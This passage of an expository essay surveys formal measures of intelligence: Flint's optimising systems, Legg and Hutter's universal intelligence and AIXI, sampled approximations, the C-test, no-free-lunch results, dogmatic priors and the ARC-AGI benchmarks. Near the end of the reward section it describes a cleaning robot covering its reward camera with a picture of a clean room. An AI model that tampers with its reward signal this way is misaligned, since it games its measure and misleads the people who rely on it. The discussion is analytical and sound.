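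Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, because the real number of changes may be much larger than ten. But the number could also be smaller, since a few initial changes might cause most of the others. If the worm had to find only three changes, the same calculation would give a K of about 3. With two, the blind search would take 46 days and K would be about 0.1. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by 6.

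They acknowledge that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison. For a small circuit in the brain, the random walk could range over the strengths of the connections, the firing rates of the cells or sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would give a different K. They think it is a virtue of the measure that researchers must state such choices openly. Stating them does make an estimate easier to criticise, as the flatworm example shows. But we can't conclude from the figures of 2 and 21 that the worm is more intelligent than the amoeba, because the two baselines depend on very different assumptions.

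### The ball in the valley

A ball rolling into a valley seems to do well on both measures, though nobody would call it intelligent. Suppose it can start anywhere in a valley of one square kilometre and always comes to rest in a hollow of one square metre at the bottom. If the baseline treats every square metre as equally likely, the ball has hit a one-in-a-million target and scores about 20 bits. Its K is also high, because it reaches the hollow much sooner than a ball moving at random would.

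We could include gravity in the baseline, which would make the ball almost certain to end up in the hollow and reduce its score to nearly zero. But if we included everything that makes an outcome predictable, other systems would lose their scores too. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a program could now play provably correct checkers. Its play is as deterministic as water running downhill, so by this reasoning it would need no optimisation power.

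Yudkowsky's own answer is close to Dennett's view of when to attribute goals. He thought it was worth describing something as an optimiser when we can predict the final outcome but not the steps. We may expect a chess champion to win without knowing her moves, whereas we can predict the ball's whole path. Yudkowsky accepted that this depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as if it were a machine with moving parts, so the test would not distinguish a person from a ball for that mind.

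Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks for the difference in the systems themselves. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger range of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. He applies the definition to the whole physical system, such as the ball together with the valley, without first dividing it into an optimiser and a thing that it optimises.

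These tests exclude some systems whose final states are very improbable. Suppose a capped bottle takes up half of a sealed box and contains 100 molecules of water. If the baseline makes each molecule equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, finding all of them inside scores 100 bits. But the bottle fails the tests because the cap only keeps the molecules where they already were, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A tree passes because it will grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down to the base.

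Flint's example from computing is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414. Under the rule Flint gives, however, a negative guess leads to −1.414 and a guess of exactly 0 makes the program stop, so his claim that it would recover from any number is too strong.

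The ball passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and still gets there if someone pushes it on the way down. Flint concludes that the ball and the valley form an optimising system, but a weak one, because it can recover from only a few kinds of disturbance. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, for example. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so a system that includes the robot is a stronger optimiser. Flint regards the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

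He also mentions a difference that doesn't depend on strength. A microscopic change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, whereas no change that small would generally make the ball roll somewhere else. The robot's memory is also a weakness, because altering a single bit might disable the robot.

According to a critical review in the comments on Flint's essay, his definition is essentially the *attractor* of dynamical systems theory, and its second test is redundant. A system that reaches its target from anywhere in the starting range will also recover from any disturbance that leaves it within that range. The definition also doesn't entirely avoid the baseline problem, since calling a target "small" requires some way of measuring size. Flint himself denies that the universe is optimising for disorder, on the grounds that nearly all of its possible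 states are disordered.

The reviewer's main objection is that Flint leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, but the ball reaches the bottom only because this valley slopes that way. It would stay still on level ground, even with a hollow ten metres away. The robot might do no better if its makers had programmed it for one valley, and we couldn't find that out by watching it succeed there, however many times it did.

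## Measuring success across all computable environments

A robot that succeeds in one valley may fail in another, so Legg and Hutter assess an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate. They informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their measure, universal intelligence, expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

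### The loop between agent and environment

The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent responds with an action a. Repeating this produces a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. Both the agent's policy π and the environment μ can involve chance, so π gives a probability for each possible next action, and μ gives one for each possible next observation and reward. If a player in the Two Coins Game guesses one head and the coins are fair, μ gives a probability of 1/2 to "one head, reward 1", and 1/4 each to "no heads, reward 0" and "two heads, reward 0".

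Legg and Hutter use reward because the agent needs a way to learn its goal. If its makers built the goal in, each agent could have only one. If the tester explained the goal in words, the test would exclude dogs and most machines. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. It requires no language, and the tester can give it for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

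Because π can depend on the whole history, an agent can learn. With two fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, one head comes up with probability 2p(1 − p) and two heads with probability p², so guessing two is better when p exceeds 2/3. Suppose p is 0.9, and a learner guesses one for ten rounds while counting heads, then switches to two. Over 100 rounds it wins about 75 times (10 × 0.18 + 90 × 0.81), compared with about 18 for a player who always guesses one. With fair coins the learner seldom has reason to switch, so the two players do about equally well, and a test that used only fair coins would not show which of them can learn.

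### A total reward of at most 1

To compare agents, we also need to decide how long to let them run. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with a total of 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000 rounds, with 900 to 936.

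The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as 0.42, and it makes little sense to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. But for any such factor there are tasks that take longer. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition and not a family of definitions with an adjustable number in each. They chose instead to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is then

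V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …,

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule if it pays a dollar for every correct guess and never ends. We can fix it by paying half a dollar for the first round, a quarter for the second, and so on, or by paying a tenth of a cent for each of 1,000 rounds. With the biased coins, the learner expects about 0.181 under the first scheme and the fixed guesser 0.180, because nearly all the money has been paid out by the time the learner switches. Under the second scheme, the learner expects 0.80 and the fixed guesser still expects 0.18. Both versions are admissible environments, so the value placed on patience still has to be chosen, now through the weight each version gets.

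### Every environment a computer can simulate

Legg and Hutter wanted the class of environments to be as large as possible, but they excluded those whose probabilities no computer could calculate. Nobody could use such an environment in a computer test, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. Environments can still include random events, because only the probabilities must be computable. No program can predict a particular run of coin tosses, but a very short one can calculate that each toss has an even chance. Some critics think the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, and that even if the universe were incomputable, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate.

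The class of computable environments is still infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is one bit longer than another's counts half as much.

This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the advice that an agent that doesn't know its environment should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what it has seen. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours agents who follow this advice, even though it sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a questioner points to a $10 note, asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note only if the player says yes. After twelve rounds a sensible player will say yes again, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern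 may say no and survive. A program for this game needs extra bits to make the thirteenth round an exception, so the game counts for less than the same game without the exception, and the sensible player scores higher overall.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, unequal weights need another justification, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite.

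A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a world with an elaborate structure that gives every agent the maximum reward, even one that does nothing. They still give this world a low weight, because Occam's razor concerns how simple a hypothesis about the world is, regardless of how easy it is to do well there. Universal intelligence therefore does not give environments more weight for being harder.

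Putting the parts together gives the score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class.

No program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1. The choice of reference machine affects an agent's score and sometimes which of two agents ranks higher.

### A specialist against a generalist

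Suppose the class contained only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, and a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

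The specialist wins because its one environment carries about 62% of the total weight, while the generalist earns only 60% of the available reward. Adding a fourth environment of complexity 6, in which the specialist again earns nothing and the generalist earns 0.6, raises the generalist's score to 0.253 and puts it ahead. If the weights of a much larger class of environments added up to 1 and the generalist kept earning 0.6 in each, it would score 0.6.

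The result here depends on the total weight of the extra environments, not their number. The generalist needs about 0.0104 more weight to match the specialist, so the specialist would stay ahead even if we added infinitely many environments whose total weight was less than that.

Legg and Hutter expect real specialists to do badly because their specialities are complex. The rules of chess, for example, take many bits to write down. If they took 1,000 bits on the reference machine, perfect chess would add at most 2^−1000 to Deep Blue's score. A lookup table that plays perfect chess would gain just as little. A thermostat that switches on when it reads "cold" does well in environments that reward this, but badly in those that reward the opposite, which are about equally simple. These low scores match how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". But a specialist would score highly if its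 speciality happened to have a very short program, and it is less clear that we would call such an agent intelligent.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the definition on a series of simple agents. The weakest acts at random. The next keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the highest average. It can exploit simple regularities in many environments, so they argue that it scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue. But it fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because its table doesn't record its previous action. An agent with a longer memory can learn to alternate.

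Memory alone isn't enough to do well on a playground slide, where an agent can either rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The rewards halve at every step. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb. In each case the agent with more memory or foresight generally scores higher, as one would hope, although Legg and Hutter admit that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to prove which of two scores higher.

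AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. If e stands for an observation together with its reward, AIXI chooses its action at step k by the rule

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ₊₁) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₂) … max(aₘ₋₁) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ) × Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × μ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ₋₁).

The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- **μ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ₋₁)** is the probability that environment μ gives to everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one imagined future up to step m, if the agent takes the listed actions.
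- **Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ)** adds up these probabilities over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more. An environment that made the agent's actual past improbable contributes little, and this is how AIXI learns.
- **(rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)** is the total reward in the imagined future.
- **Σ(eₘ), max(aₘ₋₁)** and the similar pairs before them work backwards from step m. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
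- **argmax(aₖ)** selects the action that leads to the highest total.

The backward calculation resembles Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, with an uncertain environment in place of the opponent. Universal intelligence has no last step, so m has to increase without limit.

To see how the rule behaves, suppose there are only two possible environments and every round has the same reward. The coins are either fair, with a complexity of 3, or double-headed, with a complexity of 6. The weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so fair coins are eight times as probable at first. Guessing one head then wins with probability 8/9 × 1/2, or 44%, and guessing two wins with probability 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9, or 33%, so the agent guesses one. If both coins land heads, fair coins become only twice as probable, because they both land heads just a quarter of the time. Guessing one now wins with probability 33% and guessing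 two with 50%, so the agent switches to two. It doesn't need to plan beyond the current round, because its guesses don't affect the coins.

Nobody can compute the full score Υ, because it depends on K(μ) for every environment μ. Finding K(μ) requires knowing whether any shorter program describes the same environment, but some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them. AIXI also depends on K for every environment, so it can't be computed either.

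Even if K were known, AIXI would have to consider an enormous number of futures. The Two Coins Game has three possible guesses and three possible results per round, so 20 rounds have about 10¹⁹ possible sequences. Neither formula penalizes an agent for the computation it uses, and AIXI's rule also treats the agent as separate from its environment.

### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

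Their method avoids calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, so a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Each program serves as an environment, the agent acts in it, and its AIQ is the plain average of its results. No further weighting is necessary, because short programs already come up more often. If the three environments in the example above had one program each, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the first would appear twice as often as the second and eight times as often as the third. In practice, many programs may produce the same environment, and all of them, not just the shortest, count towards its weight.

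Legg and Veness used an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. In each round, a program reads the agent's recent actions and writes out a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, including those that never stop. They also ran every program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They fixed the number of rounds instead of limiting the total reward.

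They compared six agents:

- **Random** chooses its actions at random.
- **Freq** usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
- **Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ)** are versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. The third also adjusts its own learning rate.
- **MC-AIXI** approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and trying out sample futures in it.

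Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time, faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order of the list, with MC-AIXI first and Random last. In shorter trials the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More search effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

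Legg and Veness expected this order, and they take it as a sign that the theory behaves sensibly when approximated. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because universal intelligence grew out of the theory of AIXI, and an approximation of AIXI would be expected to do well on an approximation of the score. The change in shorter trials also shows that the choice of trial length can decide which agent wins. Legg and Veness say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They varied the details of BF with little effect on the results but tried no other reference machine.

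### People against a learning program

AIQ compared programs only with one another. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to a program, Q-learning, and to 20 students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50.

Each test had seven environments, with between three and nine cells connected by random paths. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the cells in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player could see everything on the board but didn't know which character was which. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, without a skull or anything else that might identify Evil, and a green, grey or red circle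 showed them each reward.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 per step, and the people earned 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506); chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Both did worse when the pattern of movements was more complex, as measured by how much a standard compression program could shorten it. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people.

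Legg and Hutter had allowed for a result like this. They thought people would master very simple environments, but suspected that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning programs might do almost as well. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded instead that their test was not general enough, partly because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. That reason alone would be weak, because a test isn't much use if we accept only the rankings we expected.

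The experiment's design limits what it can show about how Q-learning compares with people. The agents Good and Evil never responded to what the player did, and the environments came from a restricted set that could not represent every computable one. The researchers had also tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, to find the best. Legg and Veness add that the random patterns may have suited an algorithm better than a person. With only 20 people, the experiment can't show that Q-learning and people are equal even at this task.

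More generally, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that weighting environments by simplicity gives too much importance to trivial patterns and too little to situations that involve other agents or build on earlier knowledge. The website for their anYnt project, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists a proposal for a more realistic weighting, which they called the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

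### Letter series and a language model

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, also uses a measure of complexity but involves no interaction. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. In "a, d, g, j, _", which has a complexity of 9, the answer is m. In "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _", which has a complexity of 12, two series alternate and the answer is g. The complexity measure includes a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. Legg and Hutter regard the C-test as a relative of universal intelligence, but object that it tests only passive prediction and that an agent must be more than "an insightful spectator" to succeed in the real world.

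In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) brought the C-test up to date by using a small language model in place of a minimal computer. One of his series begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the rule is to follow the Mediterranean coast clockwise. To estimate the difficulty of a series, another program looks for the cheapest hint that enables the small model to continue it correctly. The cost of a hint in bits depends on how improbable the model finds its wording after reading the series. The difficulty is then

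cost of the hint + log₂(number of word pieces the model processes).

A 20-bit hint that leads to a correct answer after 1,024 word pieces gives a difficulty of 30 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10. If the model needs no hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm. This difficulty measures how hard the solution is to find, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights measure how complex the environment is.

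Hernández-Orallo's program generated 151 series. He removed those that had inconsistent answers, those that had a rival continuation about equally simple, and those the small model couldn't continue even with a hint, which left 51. He gave these to twelve language models, which had to supply the next five terms without a mistake. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate of two-thirds at 129 bits and one-third at 190 bits. The hardest series reached 380 bits, which left room to test more capable models, although few series were near that difficulty.

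These results suggest that a tester can estimate in advance how hard a problem will be for systems more capable than the tester's own tools. The scale doesn't use human pass rates, but the small model learned from human writing, and an intelligent alien who had never heard of Croatia would do badly. Hernández-Orallo accepts that the series favour English and Western culture, but says a different model could represent another culture. He treats shared human knowledge as part of what the test should measure. This makes the test more practical than universal intelligence but less suitable for a system that resembles no human.

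According to Hernández-Orallo, SuperARC, another test published in 2026, takes the opposite approach. It mostly uses strings of zeros and ones to exclude cultural knowledge. When its makers asked language models for the rule behind a string, the models mostly answered with the equivalent of an instruction to print it. Hernández-Orallo finds this unsurprising in such a narrow setting, and criticises the test for allowing more than one continuation of a string. Neither test estimates universal intelligence, because the answers in both don't affect what comes next.

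### Whether reward can stand for any goal

Legg and Hutter argue that an agent that only maximises reward can still pursue many kinds of goal, because the environment decides what earns reward. This is their reply to the objection that such an agent is too narrow, since people want many things besides a high number on a reward channel. A dog may do everything for treats, but its trainer can give treats for fetching a ball, opening a door or finding a lost child. Similarly, the class contains environments that reward every kind of achievement a program can recognise. Even the goal of the player who only wants two dollars for the bus is included, because an environment can give a reward of 1 for reaching two dollars by the end of the evening, and nothing otherwise.

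This is a good answer to the complaint about variety, but it works less well for an agent that already has its own goal. A cat that isn't hungry may ignore the treats and spend an hour working out how to open a cupboard. It would score about the same as a cat acting at random, although it had shown considerable skill at something else. To measure that skill, the tester would have to find out what the cat already wanted and reward that. For an unfamiliar machine, this brings back all the difficulties of inferring goals from behaviour.

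Legg and Hutter also point out that an agent taught by reward has to discover what the task is as well as carry it out, so a low score doesn't show which it failed to do.

Achieving something is also different from receiving the reward signal for it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that real environments don't issue rewards. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain comes from the person's own body interpreting the event. A more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment. They warn that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

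Some computable environments allow an agent to interfere with the goal system. For example, a robot might receive a reward for each room it cleans, as reported by a camera, but it could also cover the camera with a picture of a clean room. The formula counts only the reward the agent receives, so if covering the camera brings more reward than cleaning, a robot that covers it scores higher.

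## Choosing which environments count

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Counting every environment equally would avoid favoring simplicity, but it would also give every agent the same score, at least in the cases that mathematicians have worked out exactly.

### Why equal weights don't work

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for search and optimisation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) summarises them as showing that all search methods that meet certain conditions perform exactly the same on average over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse by just as much on others.

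For example, in a two-bit prediction task, a player sees the first bit of a sequence and has to predict the second. There are four possible sequences and four fixed rules for making the prediction.

| Rule | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first bit | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| Switch to the other bit | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always say 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
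| Always say 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |

If all sequences of bits count equally, earlier bits don't help a player predict the next one. In the two-bit sequences, 0 follows each possible first bit in one sequence and 1 follows it in another, so any prediction of the second bit is right once and wrong once. Similarly, exactly two sequences of 100 bits begin with 99 zeros, and one ends in 0 and the other in 1. A player who has just seen 99 zeros therefore has no more reason to expect another zero than a player who has seen nothing.

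*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for programs that learn to label things from examples. With k possible labels and equal weight on every possible labeling, every learner mislabels (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases on average. That is half of them with two labels and 90% with ten, which is no better than guessing.

Learning helps only if some sequences have more weight than others. If 00 and 11 each have a weight of 3/8, and 01 and 10 each have 1/8, the player who predicts that the second bit will match the first is right 75% of the time, and the player who predicts a switch is right 25% of the time. Equal weights amount to the strong assumption that earlier bits don't help predict later ones, though they may look neutral.

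A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour some environments, and there is a good case for favouring simple ones. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* points out, a learner that prefers simple hypotheses can succeed whenever the data are simple, whatever their subject. But this doesn't settle which environments count as simple.

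### The same agents on another machine

A different reference machine can change which of two environments is simpler, and therefore which agent scores higher. In the earlier example, three environments had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. The specialist, which succeeded only in the first, narrowly beat the generalist, by 0.25 to 0.244. Suppose that on another machine the complexities are 3, 2 and 5 bits. The first environment now has a weight of 1/8, so the specialist's score falls to 0.125. The generalist earns 0.6 in every environment, so it still scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/32), or 0.244. The specialist now scores about half as much as the generalist, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

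The length of the translating program limits how much an environment's complexity can change, but each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Even a 100-bit translator, about as long as a dozen typed characters, could therefore change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

The problem is worse for an agent than for a program that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor with a simplicity prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a deterministic program can produce, and that switching machines changes this limit only by a constant. The predictor recovers from a bad start because it sees the correct bit after every guess. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior leads it never to try an action, it may never find out that the prior was wrong.

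### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter turn this worry into a proof about AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent departs from the policy, the reward is 0 forever, which they call going to hell. They construct a prior that makes this environment very probable.

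Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button at each step, and the foolish policy is always to press red. On a scale from 0 to 1, pressing red is worth 0.3. Pressing green is worth 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 in an ordinary one. The prior makes the hell environment 100 times as probable as all the ordinary ones together, so the expected value of pressing green is at most 1/101, or about 0.01. Because this is less than 0.3, AIXI presses red.

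AIXI will also press red next time. The two hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that keeps pressing red, so no evidence ever changes the odds of 100 to 1. Green might give the maximum reward, but AIXI would take the risk only if it expected red to give almost none. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict bits and follows a policy that gets one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

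This happens because AIXI takes long-term rewards into account. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is, as Leike and Hutter put it, so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it, and it succeeds in a prediction task.

They also construct an *indifference prior*, which brings back the no-free-lunch result. On its reference machine, every program starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. For example, if the first bit is 1, the machine treats a press of red as green and a press of green as red. All scrambling strings of the same length have the same weight, so for every environment that rewards red at some step there is an equally weighted one that rewards green. If AIXI counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps and the string is long enough to cover them, every policy is equally good, even though shorter programs still get more weight. AIXI's behaviour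 then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

### How far a score can move

The same constructions show how a tester can change a score by choosing the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's measure differs from Legg and Hutter's only in using a slightly wider class of environments and discounting later rewards.

A tester can make AIXI fail by choosing the machine that sets the weights of the environments. AIXI, running with its own prior, will take some particular first action. The tester picks a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where this action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The tester can also choose a machine that brings the score of any computable policy, including "do nothing", as close to the maximum as they like.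 Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a machine.

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one by accident. When Legg and Veness varied the details of their small programming language, the results hardly changed. The proofs show that the definition allows unreasonable machines, not that reasonable ones give very different results in practice. Its defenders therefore need a way to say which machines are reasonable.

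### Looking for a natural machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal computers by how easily they simulate one another. Every universal computer can simulate every other, but some simulations need longer programs. Müller considered moving at random from one machine to another, with a move more likely when the simulation needed a shorter program. If the share of time spent at each machine settled at a fixed value, the machines visited most could arguably be called natural. According to Leike and Hutter, no such set of fixed values exists.

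A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that can exchange programs with some ordinary machine using short translators. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the choice to which ordinary machine to use. Their figures suggest another problem, which is that a limit on translator length would exclude simple dogmas less easily than elaborate ones. In the example with the buttons, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the foolish policy, but "always press red" is very short.

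Another reply is to change the agent by adding a component to AIXI that makes it explore. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in the long run, whichever machine is chosen. But BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. Even with the added component, the agent's score still depends on how the tester weights environments.

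We could count only environments that obey the laws of nature, since no agent will meet any others. This would exclude the hell that follows a single press of a green button, or at least make it rare. But a chess club, a coral reef and the almost empty space between galaxies all obey the same laws, so we would still have to choose how much each should count. We would also have to choose what earns a reward. Requiring goals to be regular would exclude some rewards, but collecting red stones and avoiding them could both be regular goals.

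To rank agents across all computable environments, we have to decide how much each environment counts. Without such weights, we could still rank one agent above another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens in the class of all computable environments. Suppose two agents behave alike for ten steps, and then one turns left and the other right. Some computable environment produces those ten steps and then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent turned left and 0 if it turned right. Another environment does the opposite. Every policy has environments like these in which it does better than the alternatives.

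### Starting from what people know

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks human abilities should determine which environments count. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and reports that Chollet also wants to measure progress specifically against human intelligence.

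Chollet measures learning because skill doesn't always come from learning. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one has played ten games and the other ten million. The first seems to have learned better, unless its programmer had already written a strategy into it. To compare the two fairly, we have to know what each started with.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can do well without some assumptions, so a fair comparison has to specify which assumptions the learners may start with. Chollet specifies those that people seem to have before any schooling, which psychologists call *Core Knowledge*. People can take a test based on these assumptions without special preparation, but the theorems don't justify choosing this list over any other.

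The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, applies this idea. Each task in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be that every shape falls until it hits something. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other tasks shouldn't help.

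That protection weakened as models improved. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. A new task then resembles something the model has practised. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's number codes for those colours, although nobody had given the model the codes. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. The tasks may therefore have been fairly familiar to the model even if they were new to people.

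### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely only on ideas such as symmetry, gravity, objects that persist and things that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

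The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)².

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one finished every level on their first attempt. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

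The developers also selected the games for this result. They reworked any game that too few people could solve, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, describes the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. People and models did differ on these games, but we can't infer from that how they compare in general. A designer looking for games easy for AI and hard for humans could presumably have found plenty.

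Six months later, the difference had disappeared under one testing method. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and controls what it remembers.

| Model and games | Basic memory | Fuller memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
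| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

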